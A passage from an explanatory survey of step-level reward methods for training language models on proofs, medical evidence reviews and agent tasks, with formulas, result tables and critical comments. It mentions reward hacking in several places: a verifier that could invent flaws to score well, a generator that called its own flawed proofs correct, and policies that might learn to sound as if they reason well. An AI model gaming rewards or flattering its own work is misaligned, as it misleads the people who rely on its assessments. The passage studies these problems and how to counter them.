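where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier that invents a flaw and answers 0 earns as much as one that finds the real flaw. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems listed were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, without reducing the accuracy of the scores. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so the figure is not independent.

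The proof generator learns from both models. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and its reward, provided the format is right, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own score, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the assessment. The rewards below assume $m = 1$.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator agrees with the verifier |
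|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The generator always receives more reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and the most for repairing the flaw. The team added this part of the reward because a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new labels. The team obtained them by running the verifier many times on each proof. If a single reading misses a flaw 70% of the time, eight independent readings all miss it only 6% of the time. The meta-verifier then checks each reported problem, which is easier than finding one. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a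 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards in R1 partly because they need retraining, but here it made that a regular part of the method.

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best of them using the criticisms from those checks. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

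This is good evidence that the verifier remains reliable when used to select proofs, since people graded the proofs it had rated highest, but it covers only 24 problems. The team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is less convincing, because the judge was the verifier used to train the generator. The results also don't separate the contribution of the meta-verifier from that of the base model or the very large amount of computation.

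### What counts as a step in other fields

Outside ordinary mathematics, a step is easiest to check when the task already divides the work into units.

| Task | A step | Basis for its score |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | One command | A proof checker |
| Review of medical evidence | The answer to one guideline question | A reference answer |
| Medical question with a search tool | One turn of reasoning and a search or answer | A language model with a checklist |
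| Work with software tools | One turn of text and tool calls | Changes in probability from earlier training |

Step rewards have the firmest basis in formal proofs, where a proof checker guarantees that each step it accepts is valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses the Lean checker to reward individual commands. In most settings, this did better than rewarding only complete proofs.

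### Fixed rules for medical evidence reviews

A systematic review combines the results of many clinical trials, and reviewers first judge how likely each trial is to be biased. Published guidelines break this judgment into a series of questions, such as whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random, and a decision tree converts the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk of bias. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used this structure to build what they call verifiable process reward models.

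At each step the policy names the question it is addressing and answers it. A program compares both with a reference, and the reward for the whole trace is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w_t^{\text{n}}\, s_t^{\text{n}} + w_t^{\text{l}}\, s_t^{\text{l}}\right) + r_{\text{label}}$$

where $s_t^{\text{n}}$ measures whether the policy addressed the right question, $s_t^{\text{l}}$ measures whether it gave the right answer, and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. The last term rewards the correct final risk level.

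The team proves that, under GRPO, correct traces have a positive advantage on average and incorrect traces a negative one. This follows almost directly from the assumption that correct traces receive higher rewards on average. The proof does not show that the reference answers are right.

The weak point is the reference answers for the individual steps, which Llama 3.1 405B wrote. When the team asked the same model to judge risk directly, without training examples, it was right 68.4% of the time on the main test set. It may have had more guidance when it wrote the step labels, and the team had people check its annotations, but an exact comparison by fixed rules can't correct a wrong reference answer.

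The table gives F1 scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. This is the ordinary F1 score, averaged over the risk levels.

| Test set | Outcome reward | Outcome and step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CochraneForest | 70.2 | 76.7 |
| RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| RoBBR, other reviews | 45.1 | 47.2 |

The reported gain of 6.5 points is for CochraneForest alone, and the gains on the other two sets are much smaller. On CochraneForest, adding a learned step judge to the outcome reward instead gave 56.1, and adding an existing medical PRM gave 53.4. Pronesti and colleagues write that these learned rewards improved substantially on outcome-only training, but in their own results both scored well below the 70.2 from outcome-only training.

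Training with step rewards but without the outcome reward scored 35.3, barely above the untrained model's 31.6. This is surprising because the right answers to the questions should, in principle, determine the risk level. Perhaps the policy never learned to answer the questions, or the reference answers often conflicted with the reviewers' final judgments.

The team assessed the reasoning by measuring coherence, the share of cases in which the final risk level follows from the model's own answers under the guideline's decision tree. The trained model reached 89.5%, compared with 50.7% for the best untrained one. Coherence relies on the same guideline structure as the training and does not require the answers to be true. No independent measure shows how often the trained model's individual answers were right. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 87.9% accuracy and 89.5% coherence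 imply that at least 77.4% of cases are both correct and coherent, but the published figure is 75.0%.

### A checklist for medical reasoning

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores steps against a checklist, because most medical questions do not come with a decision tree. The checklist is based on the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the decision. Clinicians helped write 26 criteria. An automatic procedure then merged overlapping criteria, removed those that nearly every trace passed or nearly every trace failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. After a final review by a medical expert, 15 criteria remained.

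At each turn, the policy either searches for documents or answers, and the situation determines which criteria apply. For example, a search is judged on acquiring evidence, while a turn that follows a successful search is also judged on appraisal and application. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marks each criterion as met or unmet. The method then compares the step's score with the scores of other steps in similar situations and adds the result, weighted by 0.05, to the usual advantage for a correct answer.

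The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. The third column shows the results when the checklist score applied to the whole trace instead of to each step.

| Policy | Outcome reward | With whole-trace score | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |

The same criteria were much more useful when the method tied them to particular steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain that when one score covers the whole trace, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the policy later evaluates evidence.

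For the larger model, over half of the gain from step scores comes from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Without that benchmark, the average gain falls from 4.7 to 2.5 points. Step scores helped less when the policies had first learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, adding 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one.

Checklist scores also rose, with the larger model's score for appraising evidence going from 26.1 to 48.5. But training rewarded those same criteria, so we would expect higher scores even if the policy had learned only to sound as though it was appraising evidence. Answer accuracy is an independent check on the result, but not on the steps. The closest thing to an independent check on the steps is a set of clinician-annotated examples that the team selected to illustrate good and bad reasoning. The team acknowledges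 that a model could satisfy the checklist and still make unsupported claims.

### Reading step scores from an agent's earlier training

Estimating an agent's chance of success by returning to each step and trying again is impractical, because the agent may take actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) score steps without new labels or training by comparing the finished model with its version from before reinforcement learning.

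Suppose reinforcement learning maximizes reward but charges a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each situation $s$, the best policy takes the reference probability of an action $a$ and adjusts it according to the action's value:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives what they call the progress advantage:

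$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

If training raises one action's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the alternative's from 0.5 to 0.2, their scores with $\beta = 1$ are about 0.47 and −0.92. PRIME uses the same ratio but trains one of the models to supply it. Earlier work interpreted the ratio as a reward, which is correct only if each action has a predictable result. Oh and colleagues show that the ratio is still an advantage when users and tools respond unpredictably. Unlike the advantage defined earlier, this one does not average exactly zero, because $V^*$ includes the penalty.

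The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained policy and its true reference. Developers rarely release the true reference, so the team usually substituted the public base model. In a test on Sokoban, a puzzle game, the method picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every puzzle when it used the true reference, but it beat random choice by only 4.1 points when it used the base model.

The table gives average success rates on four benchmarks of shopping, customer service and other tool use, with eight attempts at each task.

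| Method of choosing an attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The trained reward model in the table, ThinkPRM, was built for reasoning problems, not for agents. The progress advantage helped mainly in online shopping and airline customer service. On the other two benchmarks, it did no better than a single attempt in which the model always chose its most probable next token. The team also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which favours the method. However, it reports that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

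A second test measured how well the scores separated successful attempts from failures, using the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a judge, did better for three of the four agents on retail tasks, reaching 0.85 to 0.90.

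This method's step scores were tested more independently than those of the other two. The Who & When benchmark marks the decisive mistake in failed runs by teams of agents, and the method's guess is the step it scores lowest. On one of the benchmark's two parts, the method did nearly as well as a system trained specifically for this task, although the task was difficult for all the methods.

The ratio shows what earlier training made more likely, which could include a preferred tone or format as well as useful actions. Oh and colleagues used it only to score finished attempts. If the ratio were used as a training reward, a policy might learn to exaggerate those habits, much as the video-editing agent learned to keep inspecting its material.
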